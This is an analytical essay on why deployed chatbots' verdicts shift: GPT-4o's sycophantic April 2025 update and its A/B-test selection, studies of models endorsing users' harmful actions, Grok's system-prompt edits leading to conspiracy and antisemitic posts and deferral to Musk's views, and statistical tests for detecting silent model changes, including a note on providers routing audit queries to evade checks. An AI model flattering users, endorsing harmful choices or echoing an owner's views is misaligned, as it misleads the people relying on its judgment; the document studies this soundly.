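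Their reconstruction points to a second way in which user approval shaped the model. Engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to different versions. OpenAI released a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users had preferred its answers and had been more likely to come back to it daily.

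Choosing a version in this way can increase flattery even if training uses no thumbs-up clicks. Suppose five candidates side with the user at rates that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the five rates would average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so if users always preferred the most indulgent candidate, releasing their favourite would raise the expected rate by about 4.7 points. If their preference had a correlation of only 0.5 with indulgence, the increase would be about 2.3 points. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why removing the thumbs signal while keeping the selection process might fix only part of the problem.

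### How far to trust OpenAI's account

Almost everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI or its staff, and the company had reasons to present it favourably, since a mistake with a reward signal is easier to forgive than a decision to keep people hooked. But parts of the account are credible because they embarrassed the company. OpenAI admitted that it had lacked a test for a known problem, and that it had released the model despite its testers' doubts because trial users liked it. It published this in early May, when admissions carried less legal risk than they would have after a teenage user's parents filed a wrongful-death lawsuit in August 2025.

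The early date is also a weakness. OpenAI had been investigating for only a few days, and its wording reflects that. Its admissions about testing and the launch describe decisions its staff remembered or had on record. But its claim that several changes together weakened the primary signal is a causal hypothesis about training, which could be wrong even if OpenAI was being candid.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting is the best check on OpenAI's account, although some of their sources spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. It confirms the outline, including the favourable trial results and the testers' unease. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone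 found HH too eager to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The article places this before the release but gives no date for the channel. If that order is right, the flattery was a side effect that some people at OpenAI had foreseen. That would make the company more responsible for the model's verdicts, but we would not know any more about which part of the training produced them.

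The reconstruction also gives more weight to commercial pressure. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly as an important measure. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that people come back when a product is useful. That is a fair point, because data on return visits don't show whether a person came back for good advice or for praise.

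The evidence therefore supports the claim that OpenAI chose this version, HH, partly because it did well on a measure that also served the company's business. It doesn't show that anyone there wanted a flattering model. OpenAI withdrew HH within days despite its good numbers, which counts against a plan to maximise return visits above all else. But by then users were publicly mocking the model, so withdrawing it was also in the company's commercial interest.

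Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, made a stronger allegation in a complaint filed on 14 October 2026. It accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT sycophantic, in order to keep users, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible. The complaint is only an accusation, but a court case could bring out training records and internal test results, which would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

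### The version researchers cannot retest

OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users, the withdrawn model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A chatbot that fuels the wedding guest's anger at a friend who has gone silent has probably taken the guest's side. The range of these behaviours is also more consistent with a training signal that rewards pleasing people in general than with a few new example answers on one topic. But OpenAI gave no figures for any of these behaviours, before or after the update.

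Most of the public examples don't concern blame. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Infobae recounts that a Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as endorsing harmful ideas. People shared these answers because they were striking, so the examples show that the model could respond this way but not how often it did. The public evidence lacks figures for the share of personal conflicts in which GPT-4o sided with the user before the update, during it and after the rollback.

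Researchers cannot measure that now, because they have no dated snapshot of the withdrawn version. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, it announced that the new version was also available through the API under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, and that a dated model would follow. The note on the April update does not mention an API release. Later comparisons, such as Kirgis and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5, therefore could not include the withdrawn version. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

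Users' chat histories may be the best surviving evidence outside the company. Volunteers could donate every conversation about a personal conflict from 25 to 27 April, including the dull ones, and researchers could send the same opening messages to a GPT-4o snapshot that is still available. One fixed grader could then classify the original and new replies together. The comparison would be rough, because the original replies also depended on ChatGPT's system prompt and on memories that the snapshot would lack. But it would avoid the worst problem with screenshots, since people chose those for being absurd.

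### GPT-4o's verdicts before the update

More is known about how GPT-4o judged people before April. Cheng and colleagues tested the version of 20 November 2024, which they note predates the update that caused the backlash. The eleven models in their test, including this one, cleared an average of 51% of the posters whom Reddit readers had blamed. The researchers told each model to output only the abbreviation for "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole".

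The 51% figure alone does not show whether the models tended to side with users, guessed, or favored one of the labels. The models had only two options, so one that guessed at random would clear about 50% of these authors, all of whom readers had blamed. Adding posts whose authors readers had cleared would help, because a sycophantic model would clear nearly all of those authors, while a guessing model would clear only about half.

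Two other tests in the same paper make guessing an unlikely explanation, because the models wrote free answers and a grader judged whether they endorsed the user's action. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. On more than 6,000 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone or neglecting a responsibility, they endorsed the user's actions 47% of the time. Both rates count only answers that explicitly took a side. For the harmful acts, that left a median of 1,432 answers per model, so a typical model took no clear side on most of the statements.

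These figures are averages across models, but the paper also contains direct evidence about GPT-4o. For one experiment, the researchers picked four conflicts in which readers had blamed the author but the November version of GPT-4o had not. In another example, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins. Readers thought the person should have taken the rubbish home. GPT-4o did not blame the person and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

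Five months before the notorious April update, then, GPT-4o was already excusing people whom readers blamed. The rollback could remove only what that update had added. A post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that the restored version was flattering too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote him as saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", which must include the update before the withdrawn one. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) that week also doubted that the problem had an easy fix and described it as industry-wide.

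In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic one, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. These results support OpenAI's claim that feedback can favour agreeable answers, and suggest why a trial that counts return visits might favour a flattering version.

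The experiment probably overstates how much people like flattery in itself. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Each participant talked to only one version, so the difference in ratings is between people who got approval and people who got condemnation. OpenAI's trials compared HH with other versions of GPT-4o, which presumably weren't instructed to condemn anyone. The trial users' preference for HH could have been much weaker than the preference in the experiment and still decided which version OpenAI released.

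### Which stage of training moves a model's stance

OpenAI's explanation concerns reward signals, which enter at the last stage of training. Bhatia and colleagues measured how much each stage changes the positions a model expresses. They used Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading commercial models. They asked copies saved throughout training 550 questions on eleven topics, such as abortion and immigration. Each copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

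Training on example answers usually set the model's positions, and later training on people's preferences changed them much less. The researchers suspected that the preference data was the reason, since the better and worse answers to a question in ordinary preference collections mostly differ in style and length and take much the same position. To check, they built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and labelled the supporting answer as better.

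They compared three training methods. PPO trains a separate reward model, then trains the main model to score higher on it while penalising large changes from the starting model. DPO learns directly from the pairs but still measures change against the starting model. SIMPO doesn't use the starting model for comparison, and it almost stops adjusting the model on a pair once the better answer is ahead by a fixed margin. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that support immigration.

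| Method | Ordinary preference data | Pairs with opposite positions, support labelled better |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SIMPO | +18 | +15 |

On this topic, clearly opposed pairs made a large difference only with DPO. Ordinary preference data also had a larger effect than the paper's summary suggests. On climate change, it raised support by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SIMPO.

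These results seem at first to count against OpenAI's account. Of the three methods, PPO most resembles the training on scores that OpenAI describes, and with PPO even deliberately opposed answers did not change the model's position on immigration. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and positions moved more when they relaxed that penalty. In the formula for training on scores, a heavy penalty means a small β, and if β is small enough, no plausible gap in score will reverse a verdict.

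Whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have made GPT-4o flatter people therefore depends partly on a setting that OpenAI has not disclosed, and partly on whether the ratings separated flattering answers from candid ones. If users reliably rewarded agreement, the data contained the kind of contrast that ordinary preference data lacks. A model could also become more likely to side with whoever is asking without changing its position on immigration or any other public question.

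The study makes the rest of the April update look more important. According to OpenAI, each major update involves new post-training, which starts with example answers, and the April one also contained fresher data. If GPT-4o works like these small models, new example answers could have shifted its behaviour more than a new reward signal did. The newspaper's phrase about giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked would also fit a model trained on those exchanges as examples, although OpenAI calls the thumbs data a reward signal. Bhatia and colleagues' results are compatible with OpenAI's cautious account, in which several changes combined, and fit less well with the popular account, in which the thumbs-up button alone caused the flattery.

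### The GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026

Eighteen months later OpenAI tried to reduce flattery on purpose, and this time it published before-and-after scores. GPT-6 had arrived in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record, with a model called GPT-6 Luna for people on the free and Go plans. On 29 October, OpenAI updated Luna to give more concise answers with less overly flattering language. It also published an addendum to Luna's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. Infobae reports these results from it:

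| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench (health questions), adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Answers became about 12% shorter, and every score fell. The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, which the addendum shows only in a chart, but it still made fewer than the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that an older July version of Luna remained in use in other products, so the month matters. The addendum gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new MentalHealthBench score. If the old score was equally precise, the drop of 3.05 points is about 2.2 standard errors of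 the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The scores are not enough to conclude that a less flattering model is less accurate, because OpenAI shortened the answers and toned down the flattery in the same update. Shorter answers have less room for the details that earn points on a health test. Adjusting the HealthBench score for length corrects part of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to test a version that changed only the length or only the flattery.

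The published results for Luna include health scores but don't show whether the update reduced flattery, as OpenAI intended. Infobae, citing the AI news site Mixed, notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't compare flattery before and after. The company had disclosed more a year earlier, when it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update reduced responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80%.

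Even a measured drop in flattering language would not show that Luna's moral verdicts had changed. Tom's Guide describes the update as cutting superfluous compliments and openings like "Excellent question!", but a model can drop all of those and still tell the wedding guest that they did nothing wrong. In an experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues found that an answer's taking participants' side affected how far they thought they were in the right, while a warmer and more casual style did not.

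Outsiders could have tested Luna's verdicts by putting the same unpublished conflicts to Luna and GPT-6 Sol just before and just after 29 October. Sol, the model that Plus and Pro subscribers mainly used, could have served as the comparison because the update did not change it. Researchers would have had to record the verdicts separately from the compliments, so that a terse "you were right" still counted as siding with the user. They would also have had to check that Sol's instructions stayed the same, because OpenAI revised its Model Spec that month and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

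## Grok's published instructions and its answers in mid-2025

OpenAI's rollback removed every part of an update at once, and nobody outside the company can rerun the version it withdrew. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was easier for outsiders to test in mid-2025. Grok answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to people who tag it on X, Musk's social network. From May, xAI published Grok's system prompts, and it kept revising them in ways that many users thought were political. Outsiders could therefore rerun the model with an old prompt and see which answers changed.

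The published prompts make the Grok case the closest to a controlled test. Staff at xAI wrote them, but a researcher can use them in a real experiment by running May's and July's on the same afternoon in random order and repeating each question as often as the budget allows. The main doubt is whether the model in the experiment behaves like the one people on X were talking to.

### The edit about South Africa

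On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok's reply discussed attacks on white farmers and never mentioned baseball.

xAI announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI restored the earlier prompt and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. As IT-Online reports, it promised that the public would be able to review every change.

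The mechanism is about as clear here as it was with DALL·E 2's signs. Retraining could have changed Grok's opinion of South African politics, but it is unlikely to have made Grok raise the subject in reply to a question about baseball. An instruction that accompanies every question could easily do that, and the behaviour ended after xAI removed the instruction. However, xAI never released the text of the edit, as *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) points out, so nobody can replay it. On 15 May Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) suggests that the edit may have told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives generally, and that Grok then applied this instruction to the Holocaust. Without the text of the edit, the only evidence for that wording is Grok's own description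 of its prompt.

xAI said an employee was responsible for the edit behind Grok's answers about South Africa. But Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim made in those answers, and this was the second such edit in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said that Musk had no part in it. Both edits suited Musk, which is some reason to suspect he was involved, although an employee who wanted to please him would have produced the same pattern without being asked.

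### How the New York Times replayed the prompts

The New York Times published its analysis, *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*, in early September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Times reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They reached Grok through its API, supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates between May and July, and compared the answers. They also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version sold to businesses that runs without the public instructions.

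By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. The Decoder writes that Grok still leaned left on social topics, which doesn't establish which way those answers had moved. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that they had become more left-wing. The newspaper's own sentences, reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), support heise's account. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

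For example, when asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt answered that it could not say "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents. The 8 July version of Grok called the number of genders "potentially infinite", while the 11 July version called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave two as the scientific answer.

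In the example about violence, Grok went from giving no verdict to giving one, so part of the change is in its willingness to answer. The example also differs from what Grok had said on X in June, when it told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. The two questions aren't quite the same, since a side can commit fewer attacks and kill more people, but the mismatch suggests that a replayed prompt may not reproduce the live bot's answers.

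The totals alone are weak evidence that answers to a different set of questions would also have moved mostly right. If 14 of the 41 answers moved left, between 21 and 27 moved right. If each moving answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 27 to 14 about 6% of the time. The totals don't measure the size of each move, though, and the Times had thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025), so the individual shifts may be well established. The split by subject is more informative than the totals, because random movement would be unlikely to send economic answers one way and social answers the other.

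### The unprompted version as a comparison

Unprompted Grok, the business version, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public version came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the claim that the instructions mattered, because the two versions share much of their training. It is weaker evidence that the slant was deliberate, because removing a whole prompt removes its lines on tone, length and sources along with the political ones, and a line about tone can have political effects that nobody chose.

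A better comparison would delete only the disputed lines from the prompt. In early July, xAI added two at about the same time. In one, it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and in the other, not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By testing four versions of the prompt (neither line, each alone, both), a researcher could measure what each line did and whether they reinforced each other, without xAI's help.

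Whether any version of Grok is truly unprompted is itself uncertain. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested Grok 4.7 through its API before the US midterm elections of 2026. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That finding is about a later model and doesn't show that the business version of 2025 had hidden text. It does mean that an empty prompt field is no proof of an empty prompt. (Nor would a truly unprompted model necessarily be a neutral one.)

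Kröger and Barkett used replay to test whether outsiders could detect that a prompt had changed. They wrote a second version of Grok 4's published prompt, biased towards a conservative Christian worldview, and gave both versions the same general questions about politics, society and religion. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each prompt, and measured how similar the two averages were. Then it repeatedly shuffled the answers between the two sets and compared them again. If the shuffled sets were almost never as dissimilar as the real ones, the prompts probably differed.

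The test was right in all 50 comparisons, 37 with the altered prompt and 13 with identical prompts. But all 37 used the same, rather blunt alteration, and the method can react even to a spelling mistake in a prompt. A researcher could therefore use it to decide when to look more closely at Grok, but would still need questions like NORC's to find the direction of a change.

### The July instructions and the antisemitic posts

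In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The changes then came so fast that the layers are easy to confuse:

| Date in July 2025 | Change | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 July | xAI adds the lines on biased media and "politically incorrect" claims | Published prompt |
| 7 July, 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update brings back old instructions | Unpublished prompt text |
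| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic remarks; xAI pauses its replies | Product on X |
| 9 July | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 | Model |
| 11 July | xAI tells Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Published prompt |
| 15 July | xAI restores a prompt that allows "politically incorrect" claims | Published prompt |

Grok's move to the right is the best candidate for an effect that Musk intended. He complained about particular answers before the prompt changed, which provided something like a prediction to test. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) compares the May prompt, which warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, with the July prompt, which told it to assume bias. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, thought this change explained the tilt. The article left open whether Musk had ordered it.

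One case ties an answer to Musk's wishes more directly. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR reports that Grok then named low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's. Choosing the greatest threat to a civilisation involves values, so this is closer to a moral verdict than most of the examples. But it is only one question asked on X, where answers vary by chance, and it isn't obvious how a line about political incorrectness would lead to an answer about fertility. Asking the question a hundred times with each of the published prompts, from before and after the fix, would have shown whether they accounted for the new answer.

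Grok's posts of 8 July included clear moral verdicts, approving of Adolf Hitler and of mass murder. When asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with supposed hatred of white people, it named Hitler, and it praised the methods of the Holocaust as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line, including, at first, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison. xAI instead blamed obsolete instructions that the code update late on 7 July had added and that stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see what changes, and traced the problem to three lines. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering,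 and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement above its values and reinforce any hatred already in a thread.

There are good reasons to take this account seriously. xAI said it ran ablations, which are the right kind of test, and the posts began within hours of the code update, when the published "politically incorrect" line had already been in place for about a day. An instruction to match a post's tone also explains why provocations worked so well, which the "politically incorrect" line doesn't. Still, xAI released no counts from its ablations, and Willison found that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. Outsiders could have tested whether the posts depended on both sets of instructions by adding the three quoted lines to the published prompt and rerunning the provocations on Grok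 3, with and without the "politically incorrect" line.

The prompt alone may not have caused Grok's answers. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small edit could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If both are right, training left the model unusually pliable, and the old instructions and hostile users then produced the answers. Giving the same instructions to a rival's model would have been a fair test of Bicking's point.

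Grok's prompt shaped its answers in three cases that spring and summer, and responsibility differs in each. The turn to the right fits what Musk said he wanted. According to xAI, an employee wrote the South African answers into the prompt. Nobody appears to have wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI disowned that result within days, but the people who wrote and later revived the instructions behind it still caused it.

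The withdrawal also gave the Times a fourth observation. According to heise, xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers sharply left, and a further update reversed this days later. This comes close to the repeated-treatment design that outsiders can rarely use. The repetition is imperfect because the text of 11 July differed from what xAI had removed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also lists the "politically incorrect" line, now requiring "empirical evidence", among the instructions xAI revised around the time of its apology. That is hard to reconcile with the line returning only on 15 July, but xAI kept more than one prompt file, so the two reports may describe different files.

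### What a replayed prompt leaves out

A replay can include only the instructions that were published. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urges the company to automate this. Anyone who replayed the published prompt for 8 July would have lacked the three lines that xAI blamed, and might have concluded that the instructions were harmless.

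The reporters' results also depend on which model they used. A replay can use one model throughout, but the public product changed on 9 July, when Grok 4 arrived. If the reporters ran every prompt on one model, their results show the effect of the prompts alone but describe a combination of prompt and model that users may never have encountered. If they switched to Grok 4 for the later prompts, the change in the answer about genders combines the effects of new instructions and new training. Musk had also asked X users in June for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, so he evidently meant to change more than the prompt.

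Grok's answers can change even when its prompt does not. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or different search results could explain this.

Search is probably the biggest gap between Grok's published instructions and its answers. xAI explained in July that when Grok 4 was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said. Willison watched it search X for Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Palestine. A verdict formed this way can change when Musk posts something new, even if the model and the prompt stay the same. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". In a comment in the prompt, xAI conceded that following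 its developers' views was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI and promised a fix to the model itself, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports.

Convovo's later study suggests that search can have a large effect on Grok's answers. When the researchers told Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, it recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers. In a sample of 30 races with search turned off, it made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the study also found that the consumer app declined to answer the direct question that the API answered. A replay in August of a prompt from May would likewise have drawn on August's web pages unless the reporters turned search off.

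Finally, many of the questions were not moral ones. Which side committed more violence, for example, is a factual question, even if the answer assigns blame. On abortion and discrimination, which are moral issues, Grok's answers mostly moved left. The Times's result is therefore good evidence that written instructions can change political answers, but not that Grok's moral verdicts moved right along with its economic ones.

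### Neutrality and the limits of instructions

Musk and xAI said throughout that they wanted Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". One of the revised July instructions let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Moving to the right is compatible with that aim if Grok started out on the left, and Musk's complaint that it did had some independent support. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports a study in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. This seems to conflict with the newspaper's finding that the unprompted version was fairly neutral, though ratings by ordinary readers and scores on a survey measure different things. Replay can show that a prompt changed an answer, but not which answer would be neutral.

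The leftward movement on social issues is evidence against the simplest theory, that Grok repeated whatever its owner thought. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. The Times's results are consistent with that, but they also show that a sentence controls the direction of the change poorly. The published lines contained no position on abortion. They were instructions to distrust the media and to make unpopular claims if the evidence was good, so Grok had to infer positions on particular issues. That may have moved its answers towards Musk's views on taxes and away from them on discrimination, because of what it had learned in training about the evidence on each issue. This is a guess, but it could be tested. If it is right, an instruction that states a position outright should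 move answers in that direction much more reliably.

### Tests of Grok in 2026

In early 2026, xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20, which a spokesperson called "the only non-woke AI in existence". Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* describes the evidence that Musk and others circulated, mostly screenshots of rival chatbots answering the same question. Some of the questions asked for moral verdicts. When asked whether Trump had been right to authorise a strike on Iran, Grok answered "yes", ChatGPT answered "no", and Gemini and Claude declined to choose. But screenshots of four products on one day cannot show that the update changed Grok, because the previous version might also have answered "yes".

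*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides a before-and-after test. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked Grok about abortion, and pressed it twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran the script on Grok 3 in February and on Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each political identity, and used one model to grade both sets. Scores run from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 and cover only answers that took a position.

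| Scripted user | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers only) | 0.8 |

On abortion, Grok 3 told both liberals and conservatives roughly what they wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 stopped doing so for liberals but continued for conservatives, and it answered conservatives more often than before. A simple bias score would have hidden nearly all of this, because the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72 overall when Timoneda scored refusals as a neutral 5. Without that scoring, the averages cover only the conversations that got an answer, and those differed between versions. It is fair to say that Grok moved right on abortion for liberal users, but moderate conservatives received less restrictive answers from the newer model.

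The two releases differ in their training as well as in any instructions xAI may have written for them, and Timoneda leaves open whether xAI intended the result. Querying Grok 3 again could have helped separate the effects of instructions from those of training, but the model is no longer available. Grok 4.3's answers did not match Musk's politics on every topic. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 40% of its answers in a 2026 Washington Post test contained only left-leaning arguments, and its one-sided answers leaned left more often than right. On trans rights, however, it gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's position. The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that topic. That is plausible, but without an earlier version to compare, the training data or the sources Grok searched could explain the match equally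 well.

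## What undisclosed changes leave unknown

xAI published Grok's prompts, and OpenAI explained its GPT-4o rollback within days, but most changes to deployed models come with no such account. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the missed wedding in March, asks again in May, and gets a harsher verdict the second time. The release notes mention nothing relevant. The user then doesn't know whether the model changed at all, when it changed, which part of the system changed, or why anyone changed it. Outsiders can often establish that a model changed and roughly when. They can seldom tell which part changed, and the answers alone never show why.

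### Detecting a silent change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Kaplan recounts, they reported large changes on several tasks. They also found that the same version gave different answers to a repeated question, 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. They knew they were comparing different versions, but an outsider watching an unlabelled model has to infer from its output that the version has changed.

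*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical question: do two sets of answers, collected at different times or from different companies, come from the same distribution? As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the test compares two answers position by position, checking whether the characters or tokens match. It then calculates

difference = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

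If the model hasn't changed, new answers resemble old ones about as much as the old ones resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. The method needs only text, so it works on any model that answers questions.

If the model's weights are public, an auditor can instead compare the service with a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among them using the copy's probabilities. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly if the two models are the same. An uneven spread could mean the company has compressed the model, trained it further, altered its prompt or replaced it, and the test doesn't distinguish between these. The auditor has to make the questions look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest company that recognised an audit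 could send those questions to the genuine model.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. With these, monitoring requires far fewer responses. Suppose a model's chance of beginning its answer with "yes" falls from 70% to 60%. Reliably detecting this from the words alone takes about 350 answers on each date. With log probabilities, one response on each date gives that date's probability directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by the servers.

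Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. They send the letter "x", request a single token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. They average each candidate's value over a batch of requests, do the same for a later batch, and measure how far apart the averages are. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test that compares texts. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is the address at which a particular company serves a particular model.)

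Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They look for prompts on which a model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied, and they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, to its minimum. If d is the gap between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature, the model chooses the first token over the second with probability

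p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

At a temperature of 0.01, two exactly tied tokens each appear half the time. If a slight change to the model widens the gap between their scores to 0.05, the first token appears 99.3% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, where the gap might be 1, the same change would make no visible difference. The researchers put five near-tied prompts to the model three times each. If the tokens were still tied, the three replies would match on all five prompts in only about one test in a thousand.

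### What monitoring has found

The log-probability test ran hourly on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which many companies host. They flagged one on xAI's Grok 4 and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The OpenAI endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so if changes occur independently across endpoints, their true rate was probably below 0.43 per endpoint per year, half the average of 0.86 for all providers. This supports OpenAI's promise that its dated snapshots stay fixed. An endpoint on Microsoft's Azure service named gpt-4o, with no date, did change once.

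Chauvin and colleagues used the test with tied tokens to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days in early 2026 and found eight lasting changes. Only one had a direct explanation. The public change log of Together AI, a hosting company, showed that from 29 January it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two others may reflect a similar swap between versions of DeepSeek. For the other five, the researchers had a date but no explanation of what had happened.

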